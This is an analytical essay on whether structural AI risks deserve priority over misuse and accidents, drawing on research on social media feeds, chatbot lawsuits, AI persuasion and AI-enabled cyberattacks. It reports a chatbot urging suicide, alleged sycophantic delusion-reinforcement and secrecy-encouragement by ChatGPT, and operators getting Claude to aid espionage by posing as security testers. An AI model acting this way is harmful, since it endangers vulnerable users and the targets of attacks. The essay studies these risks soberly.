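# Should hard-to-foresee AI risks take priority over misuse and accidents?

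## The claim and what it would take to establish it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in several ways. A fraudster can use it to imitate a relative's voice on the phone. A self-driving car can misread a junction. Companies and governments can also compete so hard to build the technology that they take risks they would rather avoid, and no one is obviously responsible for the harm that follows. People who want to reduce these dangers have limited money, staff and political attention, so they have to decide which dangers should get more.

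In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute and Florida Atlantic University wrote that the intersection of technological and social systems, with "complex nonlinear dynamics" such as a geopolitical race, "poses a more pressing and near-term challenge to international security" than bad actors or accidents do. Kilian grants in the same sentence that work on bad actors and accidents "remains vital", and nobody proposes to stop catching criminals who use AI or testing AI systems for faults. Kilian's ranking, if it is right, bears on where additional funding, analysts and ministers' time should go.

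### Misuse, accident and structure

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), in which the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the then-prevailing habit of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents.

Misuse is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, such as a phishing scam that relies on faked audio. An accident is harm from an AI system behaving in a way its developer or user did not intend. The standard example is a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. The term also covers misaligned behaviour, where a system pursues something its makers did not want. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the proximate cause, the last event before the harm. This leads policymakers towards remedies at that same point, such as keeping the tool away from criminals or making the engineer more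 careful.

Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, power and trust among many actors, or from how these shape AI, with no single culprit or fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

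In the Uber case, existing pressures made an AI system more dangerous, but AI can also change the pressures themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might help a state track its rivals' missiles and submarines. A rival that feared losing its ability to strike back would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed could be fought without any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their working assumption is that in many situations the risk would stay much the same even if any one person behaved better.

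In a post of January 2022, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, gave the two directions names: "AI risks with structural causes", which covers the Uber crash, and "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", which covers the nuclear example. Kilian took over this division, relabelled it and added to it, which gives three types:

- *Antecedent structural causes*: social forces that make AI more dangerous, as when commercial or geopolitical rivalry pushes a developer to release a model before testing it properly. Kilian also puts the software world's norm of open release here, because outsiders can strip the safeguards from a model that anyone may download.
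- *Antecedent AI system causes*: AI capabilities that alter society, as when social media algorithms shift public opinion, or when a model lowers the skill that someone needs to design a biological weapon.
- *Deleterious feedback loops*: cases where the two feed each other. Firms cut corners to stay ahead, states invest more because they fear falling behind, and the investment sharpens the competition between firms.

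Kilian sees trust, power and incentives as the drivers of all three, acting on individuals, organisations, states and the world as a whole. In one of the paper's chains of events, a state does not trust a rival to hold back, so it puts untested AI into its strategic defences. The rival sees the balance between attack and defence shifting and responds, which raises the chance of a critical failure or an unintended escalation on both sides.

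### Why the categories are hard to rank

A biological weapon designed with AI is misuse on any ordinary reading, but Kilian classifies it as a structural risk because the technology changed who could make one. That is defensible, though it shows how much the categories overlap, which makes it strange to rank them.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, puts much more emphasis on the overlap. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, is structural, "like climate change". He expects developers to deploy systems recklessly because they collect the gains while everybody shares the danger. In his view, calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse implies a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy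 the world and most people are merely willing to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

The replies to Krueger's post defend the terms "accident" and "misuse", with some success. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though no one in particular did wrong. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep distinguishing outcomes that the people who switched on a system wanted from outcomes they didn't, because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about villains. But he conceded that some catastrophes may fit neither category. Suppose two countries each use AI to try to win a war, and the fighting kills everyone. The systems would have done what their designers intended, and neither country would have to be a bad actor.

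A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post recommended the finer scale that lawyers use, which places known side effects, recklessness and negligence between intent and pure accident. Much of what Krueger has in mind would fall into those middle categories. Clarke, answering criticism under the same post, was by then less keen on the terminology. Clarke wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often through a mixture. A risk could be called structural when incentives are *mostly* to blame, but Clarke found it "pretty unclear" what "mostly" means. Official categories can overlap too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which divides its subject into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, warns that the three are not mutually exclusive.

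Clarke and Whittlestone treated structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk. If this is right, they argued, it makes no sense to ask how much to prioritise "structural risk", because the phrase doesn't refer to a separate set of risks. Kilian partly agrees, writing that structural risks "can be framed more clearly as a perspective" and that sorting them is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". If both of these statements hold, the ranking of such risks above misuse and accidents has to be reworded.

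The claim could still hold in another form. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how much efforts to shape actors' incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other interventions. This compares kinds of work instead of kinds of risk. Liability law, regulation, and agreements between rivals would be weighed against safeguards that stop criminals from using a model and tests that catch a faulty one. A crash like Uber's would then not need to be assigned to one kind of risk before asking what would have prevented it most cheaply.

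### The argument, premise by premise

With that repair made, Kilian's case comes to something like this:

1. Structural forces drive accidents and misuse.
2. Their effects are hard to foresee, so anyone who waits for evidence will act late.
3. They are already at work.
4. They are neglected.
5. The next unit of effort does more good on them than on bad actors or faulty systems directly.

The paper includes some form of the first four but not the fifth. Without the fifth, the others show only that structure deserves attention.

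The first premise is fairly well supported, though some of the historical evidence for it is weak. Kilian calls the direct links between technological progress and conflict "tenuous", and Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who cite the idea that rigid railway timetables helped to bring on the First World War, note that scholars still debate it. Better evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. The plan sets structural risks aside to concentrate on misuse and misalignment, but it acknowledges that if one developer adds safeguards against misuse and others do not, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. Relations between competing developers therefore limit how well such safeguards can work.

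The upstream cause of a harm is only sometimes the best place to intervene. Policies that reduce smoking can prevent more cancer deaths than the same money spent on chemotherapy, and the case for working on structural causes relies on such comparisons. But a sprinkler is worth fitting whether or not anybody reforms the building trade. The best place to intervene depends largely on how many people could set off the harm. If hundreds could, stopping one of them achieves little, and it is better to change the underlying conditions. If the harm has to pass through the servers of three or four companies, safeguards there may stop most of it without changing anyone's motives.

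The second premise rests mainly on one example. Kilian writes that the effects of content-selection algorithms on teenage suicide and voting "were not on anyone's radar" until the technology reached a certain level of sophistication, and that the same is probably true in areas nobody has yet considered. A forum post, *What we're missing*, makes a parallel case using the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who worried that Britain would run out of coal and so never explored what would happen if it kept burning it. Misuse and misalignment may be similar "first hurdles", so obvious that people overlook the risks behind them.

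DeepMind's plan argues for waiting for evidence before acting on most risks, on the grounds that premature rules often backfire. Under this approach, developers should release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and then design measures to address those problems. The plan recommends precaution before the evidence is in only for severe harms, meaning those large enough to significantly harm humanity. It defines structural risks partly as those whose cause extends over so long a period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it".

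That contradicts Kilian's "near-term". The conflict eases a little if "pressing" can describe either a harm that will arrive soon or one whose remedy takes so long that work has to begin soon. Kilian concedes that international norms and regulation involve "significant costs and long time horizons". If a treaty takes fifteen years to negotiate, a danger twenty years away is already urgent, and there is less time to spare than DeepMind suggests. The premise that work has to begin soon is much easier to defend than the claim that the harms themselves are near.

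Another difficulty is that early money has no target if nobody can foresee the effects. Kilian accepts that planners are unlikely to understand specific effects in advance, but replies that mapping the plausible paths can still guide decisions. Perhaps it can, but the reply shows that the argument conflates how foreseeable a risk is with what kind of cause it has. The slip occurs just after the paper calls for evaluating "over-the-horizon risks", those whose form, timing or likelihood nobody can yet state well enough to plan for them specifically. The next sentence begins with "Thus" and ranks the interplay of technology and society above accidents and misuse.

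These are independent properties, and it is easy to find an example of every combination:

| | Visible now | Over the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Phishing with faked audio | An attack with a weapon that AI has yet to help invent |
| Accident | A self-driving car misreads a junction | An AI system designs a compound with destructive properties that nobody suspected |
| Structural | Developers race one another to release | A social effect of AI that today's researchers have not thought of |

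The race between developers, Kilian's leading example, is a structural risk that is already visible, while a novel attack is a form of misuse that may surprise everyone. DeepMind acknowledges a gap of this sort in its plan, which concentrates on risks in the foreseeable future. It says the plan would be stronger if it also covered developments such as AI scientists inventing technologies that favour attackers.

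The right-hand column and the bottom row call for different work. A government preparing for surprises of any kind needs foresight exercises, early warning and spare capacity. To deal with a visible race, it needs negotiators, and perhaps regulators with the power to hold everyone to the same rule. Much of Kilian's research programme, with its scenarios, simulations and wargames, is suited to surprises. A reader who thinks races between states are the main danger could reasonably ask why additional money should go to discovering unknown risks.

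The evidence for the third premise, that structural forces are already at work, varies with the force in question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the deployment of general-purpose AI is already affecting labour markets and the information that people rely on. But *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human intervention), calls the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical". These findings can both be true, because social media feeds and races have existed long enough to have effects, while large populations of agents are new.

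The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) challenges the claim more directly, ranking the risks nearly the other way round. Its writing group is mostly from Chinese institutions, with contributors from several other countries. The report lists misuse and crime, threats to the integrity of information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns now, because these have already caused tangible harm "to a considerable extent". It describes structural effects as gradually building up in areas such as employment and education. It recommends responding quickly to frequent, fast-spreading harms, and using sustained monitoring and early adjustment where effects build up slowly.

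That assessment is limited as evidence against Kilian for two reasons. It excludes military uses of AI, while Kilian's claim is about international security. It also draws partly on statistics of recorded incidents, which are dated events, usually with a victim, so a slow loss of trust between states would never be counted. Still, the assessment rests on more evidence of harm than Kilian offers for the opposite order of priority, and it considered structural risks but judged that they left more time to act.

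Whether the fourth premise, neglect, holds depends partly on where one looks. Kilian reports that research on the dynamics of structural risk "remains limited", with exceptions in strategic weapons and rapid social change. DeepMind's plan and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of leading AI companies, both leave the subject out. DeepMind's reason is that these problems are complex, a single technical solution is unlikely, and even deciding what would count as a solution may need a wider political discussion. Omitting a problem from a technical plan for these reasons is weak evidence that society is neglecting it. Diplomats, competition authorities and labour economists all work on parts of structural risk, often under other names.

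### What "more pressing" has to mean

That leaves the fifth premise, which needs a definition before anyone can test it. To give one kind of work priority is to hold that the next unit of effort achieves more there than elsewhere. Roughly,

value of the next unit ≈ probability × severity × fraction removed

where the probability and severity are those of the harm in question, and the last term is the share of it that one more unit of effort would remove. That share is the problem's tractability. Where a single piece of work reduces several harms, one adds up the results.

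In an invented example, the expected harm (probability times severity) is 100 units a year from misuse, 60 from accidents and 40 from harms with no culprit, with each harm counted once. Ten more people working on safeguards against misuse would remove 2 per cent of the harm from misuse, or 2 units. Ten more people working on the competition between developers would affect all three kinds of harm, which total 200 units. If they removed 0.5 per cent of that total, they would prevent 1 unit of harm, and the safeguards would be the better use of staff. If they removed 1.5 per cent, they would prevent 3 units, and Kilian would be right.

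The first premise is true in both versions of the example. Work on incentives bears on twice as much harm as the safeguards do, so a 1 per cent effect from it does as much good as a 2 per cent effect from them. This advantage would be larger if structure lay behind as much of the danger as Krueger believes. But we would still need to know whether ten more people could shift a contest between great powers by 1 per cent, or at all.

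Neglect affects the last term, the share of the risk removed. The first people in a field usually find the easiest improvements, so a new arrival may contribute more in a field with few people. But a field may also have few people because the work is very hard, in which case even the first person would remove only a small share.

Kilian's paper does not supply these quantities. It "posits" the ranking rather than demonstrating it. The ranking appears in neither the original abstract of June 2024 nor the revised one of May 2025. The original suggests only that accidents and misuse are "interconnected and influenced by a larger sociotechnical system", and the paper's closing policy section puts all three kinds of risk "under the same umbrella". Kilian writes that measuring structural risk seems implausible or at least "difficult and imprecise".

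The paper proposes an index that would score countries or organisations on how fast AI is spreading, how deeply commerce and the armed forces have adopted it, how policy is developing and how dependent people have become. Kilian states that these measures would not directly quantify any specific risk. The index has no measure of misuse or accidents to compare with the others, and none of what it would cost to lower a score. The simulations are also only proposed. The paper suggests that early investment "can dramatically reduce the downstream costs of failure", which may well be true, but it gives no estimate with this claim.

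Kilian does not have the numbers, but nobody else does either. This is deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. All of these problems are present here. Kilian and the World Internet Conference disagree about which harms are near, Kilian and DeepMind's planners disagree about whether waiting works, and there is no common scale for comparing a stolen bank balance with a weakened democracy. Planners have methods that do not need agreed probabilities, but those methods still require some idea of what each measure would achieve.

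Past cases can help with that last point, though they cannot give us the odds for the next decade. For a harm that has already happened, we can ask who foresaw it, what a safeguard at the last step would have cost, and whether anyone could have changed the incentives behind it. A case counts against Kilian's ranking if a cheap safeguard would have been enough, and in favour of it if the safeguard existed but competition led someone to switch it off, as at Uber.

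## Social media feeds and chatbot companions: were these harms unforeseen?

Kilian's main example of unforeseen harm comes from recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts people see on social media. Kilian repeats the common belief that social media contributed to the Brexit vote and the result of the 2016 US election, and states outright that algorithmic feeds incited violence in the civil conflicts of Ethiopia and Myanmar. If nobody foresaw these harms, there is a good case for paying people to look for the next one. But if companies and governments heard warnings and did nothing, another warning would have changed little, and the money would do more good if spent on giving someone a reason to act.

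### Who had warned about feeds

Taken literally, the claim that nobody was thinking about these effects is false. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser published *The Filter Bubble*, a popular book arguing that personalised search results and feeds would hide opposing views and so weaken democracy. Twitter, now X, introduced its feed algorithm five years later, in 2016, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2019 Facebook's researchers told colleagues that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The public found out in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the researchers' slides. Facebook disputed the newspaper's reading of them.

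Kilian hedges by referring to a threshold of sophistication, but the paper never dates that threshold, so it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

Somebody has predicted almost every effect of almost every technology, so a better test of foresight is whether a planner at the time could have used the prediction. Pariser's 2011 warning about filter bubbles was only half right. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube have found little evidence of filter bubbles, and on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted traditional news media, which is a different problem. The obvious remedy for a filter bubble is to show people more from the other side, but field experiments along these lines have both lowered and raised polarisation, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective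 Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A government that acted on Pariser's warning at the time might well have funded the wrong remedy.

### How a feed can move opinion

An engagement-ranked feed estimates how likely the user is to click on, reply to or share each available post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The user's response becomes data for the next round of ranking. Piccardi and colleagues describe the usual worry as a loop in which people respond to posts that match their politics, the system shows them more of the same, and their views harden. Kilian, drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, adds that an algorithm may gradually make people's preferences easier to predict, which tends to mean more extreme, and this can happen without any engineer intending it.

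There are simpler possibilities. Hostile posts might make readers hostile whether or not they respond. A feed might also introduce people to accounts that they then choose to keep following.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

The best-known experiments took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change what consenting users saw. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers replaced the algorithm's selection with a chronological feed. Participants spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less incivility. In another study, summarised in CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, researchers removed most reshared posts from people's feeds for three months. Participants saw far less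 political news and knew less about it afterwards. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the project, said in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) that they did not know why. They offered three possible explanations: a few months may have been too short, the platforms may already have been around too long, or people may also get their news from other places.

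A later experiment suggests another explanation. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. They had recorded which feed each person used before, so they could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and off separately. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view President Zelensky of Ukraine positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

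The asymmetry probably comes from the accounts people followed. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and users who left the algorithmic feed kept following the activists it had shown them. If much of the effect comes with first exposure and then lasts, Meta's experiments could have found no effect even if the algorithm had changed people substantially, because they removed it from users who had already used it for years.

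This result comes from the 1,206 participants who were not using X's default feed, and people who avoid an algorithm may respond to it unusually. The switch also did not affect party loyalty or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party). The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identity may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

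Partisan hostility did change when researchers targeted it directly. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. After three days of normal use, the extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. However, the two-degree warming came from removing about nine-tenths of the hostile material, and the margins of error for both changes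 extend almost to zero.

In the same experiment, pushing hostile posts down made no detectable difference to how long people spent on X or how often they shared things, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. If that holds on a larger scale, X could adopt this safeguard without losing much engagement, which counts against Kilian's ranking. A chronological feed may be an even simpler safeguard that works as well. In the experiment behind *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), it left partisans with less animosity than an engagement-ranked feed, and feeds that demoted or removed hostile posts did no measurably better. But Piccardi and colleagues also note that platforms have lacked strong incentives to deal with polarisation, so somebody would still have to make them adopt a safeguard.

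### Why these experiments cannot measure a change in society

All these studies randomise individuals, which limits what they can find. Write Y(a, s) for a person's average hostility, where a is 1 if that person has the algorithmic feed and 0 if not, and s is the share of everybody else who has it. In a society where nearly everyone uses the algorithm, an experiment on a few thousand people measures

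Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

But a historian who asks what algorithmic feeds did to the country wants Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which equals

[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

Algorithmic feeds can also affect people indirectly, by changing how others behave. A politician who learns that insults spread well online may start using them on television, where they reach people with chronological feeds and people with no feed at all. An experiment that compares users of algorithmic and chronological feeds misses this effect because both groups are exposed to it. To use invented numbers, if algorithmic feeds raised everyone's hostility by 10 points, 2 through what people saw in their own feeds and 8 through changes in how politicians and journalists behave, even a perfect experiment would measure only the 2.

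The right-hand bracket could also be zero or negative. Meta's null results are therefore compatible with a large effect on society, but they give us no reason to believe there is one. Kilian's claims about elections and civil wars concern this quantity, and experiments on individuals cannot confirm or refute them.

Researchers can sometimes get closer by comparing whole communities. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin did this in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), using Facebook's gradual rollout to American colleges from 2004. Students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived on their campus. Facebook had no News Feed until September 2006, so recommendation algorithms are unlikely to explain most of the decline. Another approach is to model the whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates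 how the effects of a change grow with the share of users it covers. Under chronological feeds, its model predicts less engagement on average, but spread more evenly across the accounts people already follow. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how people behave.

It is even harder to establish how much social media contributed to Kilian's other example, teenage suicide. In August 2026 Meta ended a trial over teenage social media addiction by settling and agreeing to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion. The settlement shows that Meta preferred paying to continuing the case, but we can't infer from it how many teenagers would be alive or well if Instagram had ranked its posts differently.

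### Chatbots that agree too much

With chatbots, the warnings came much earlier and were more accurate. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Users confided in it so readily that Weizenbaum was alarmed, and ten years later he wrote that even short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In October 2020 the health technology company Nabla tested a medical chatbot based on the language model GPT-3. When a mock patient asked whether to commit suicide, it replied that the patient should. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that people would think humanlike systems were more human than they are, rely on them too much and become easier to manipulate. OpenAI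 did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

On 14 October 2026 eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Iowa also alleges that it coached people to commit suicide, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had told the chatbot. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, and there are also dozens of private suits.

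OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. Levy also reports that, by the company's figures, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity, and the average teenager spends under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures have little bearing on the case against the company, because the alleged harm falls on a small number of vulnerable people, some of whom may talk to a chatbot for hours.

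If the allegations are true, encouraging a delusion is an accident in this debate's sense, because OpenAI did not want it to happen. The states give a structural explanation, which is that a company whose product must hold people's attention has a reason to make it flattering. Uber's engineers similarly had a reason to switch off their brake. The courts have not yet decided whether the states' explanation is right.

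Courts may find it easier to assign responsibility for harms from chatbots than for harms from social media feeds. A chatbot leaves a transcript, so a judge can read what it wrote to a particular person in the days before a death. Whether that person would have died anyway is a hard question, but courts regularly deal with questions like it. Public health researchers need to compare the rate of psychosis or suicide among users with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots. Lawsuits alone can't show that chatbots raise these rates, because any product with enough users will have some who become delusional for unrelated reasons.

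### Companions and loneliness

Surveys cover more people. In 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so many of those with AI companions must also have had human friends. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey like this cannot establish whether using AI that way caused it.

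The survey doesn't show that AI companions make people lonely. Lonely people have more reason to want a companion, so the results would look the same if chatbots had no effect on them, or even helped a little. Something else might also cause both loneliness and companion use. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate*, a local news report from November 2026, describes an international study that linked young people's wellbeing more strongly with safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than with online habits, though it did identify short-video scrolling and digital attachment as concerns. A teenager from an unhappy home could easily be both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

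To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or offer chatbot companions to some people at random and compare them with the rest. Even a good trial would have the same problem as the feed experiments. If half of a school class spends its evenings with chatbots, the other half has fewer people to go out with, and both groups may end up lonelier.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

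A feared harm can also turn out smaller than expected. People did foresee persuasion by AI, and it is already strong in overt conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran nearly 19,000 conversations and found AI systems more persuasive than world championship debaters. The systems were also almost three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity. The political worry is that a company could quietly tell its chatbot to push a view on millions of users, which would be misuse.

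Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and the other features of a commercial product, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

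The eight weeks of covert influence moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could be zero.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade people, since after five weeks only a third of participants with the covert version had seen basic income mentioned. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40 per cent never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues estimate that receiving an argument shifted people's views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a long discussion full of facts. Participants with the covert version were also somewhat more likely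 to find the chatbot biased, and less inclined to keep using it.

Feeds look more politically influential than chatbots, at least for now, perhaps because they can show users political content without being asked. About a third of the posts that participants saw in Piccardi's experiment were political, although the researchers had screened out people whose feeds contained almost no politics. In one week of September 2026, only about 6 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.5 per cent on elections or voting.

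The experiment could understate the danger because the instructions were restrained, nobody had trained the model to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. It could also overstate the danger, because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. One point could still decide a close election. On this evidence, though, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) seems right that success in a study has not yet led to visible influence outside it. Covert persuasion is also fairly easy to check for at the last step, because auditors can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and see whether its answers start to favor one side.

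### Unforeseen or ignored

Kilian's precedent now looks weaker, though it still has some force. A few people foresaw the harm from flattering chatbots, and more horizon scanning in 2021 would have added little to what Weizenbaum had written in 1976. But it would be unfair to say that everyone simply ignored the warning, because DeepMind's paper listed 21 risks. Readers couldn't tell which would lead to many lawsuits five years later and which, like manipulation, would so far look modest in a field experiment. Critics of social media feeds expected political effects but got the mechanism wrong.

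In each case, planners lacked measurements. Nobody can now test what feeds did to a country, because there is no comparable country left without them. Before a product spreads, a government could pay for surveys of loneliness, trust and political hostility, and ask the company to release it in some regions before others. This would cost very little compared with a treaty, and nobody would have to guess the right harm in advance. The measurement has to start early, however, and on this point the evidence favours Kilian over those who would wait and correct mistakes later. If X's algorithm changed whom people follow, and they kept following those accounts after it was gone, then removing the algorithm late will not reverse that change.

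The lawsuits are a more direct test of whether work on incentives is effective. Instagram launched in 2010, and 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023. The first state lawsuit over ChatGPT came less than four years after its release. After settling, Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures, and OpenAI now asks the states for rules that apply to the whole industry. A company that has to pay for safeguards has good reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. Consumer protection law has therefore changed what at least one very large company wants from regulators, though only after teenagers had been using its products for many years.

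## AI-enabled cyberattacks: the case for putting bad actors first

A cyberattack is usually the work of someone who picks a victim and means to do damage, whereas social media feeds and chatbots can do harm that nobody wants. Such attacks are the best evidence for reversing Kilian's priority and putting the next unit of effort into stopping bad actors.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues tried to forecast what bad actors would do with AI. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years. They left out "system-level threats" that arise between people who mean no harm, such as a race to the bottom on safety, which they called "real, important, and urgent" but outside their scope. The report is therefore not evidence that misuse matters more than these threats.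 Allan Dafoe, one of the co-authors, went on to write the 2019 essay on structural risk with Zwetsloot.

### What the 2018 report expected

At the time, a fraudster could send a crude message to a million people or spend days on a convincing message to one. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease this trade-off by doing skilled work cheaply. More people would be able to attack, and they would attack more often and target victims who had not been worth the trouble before. The researchers also expected convincing imitations of real voices and software that finds flaws by itself and adapts when the target responds. They thought attacks would become more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI systems.

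When Brundage and colleagues forecast automated hacking within five years, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. There was still little evidence of such attacks when that period ended in early 2023. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker of reported attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, lists five for 2023 and 27 for 2024. In all 27, the AI did no more than assist a human attacker. The forecast was therefore a couple of years too early, though Brundage and colleagues had warned that some of their scenarios might not be possible within five years.

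### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms testing defences. Claude also made things up, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

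In November 2026, Google's analysts described what they believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers' data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Methods it had seen in one state-linked group in 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including less skilled attackers and lone individuals. Criminals reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The attackers all used Anthropic's less capable models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest ones, which have extra safeguards.

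Government tests support the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. This attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

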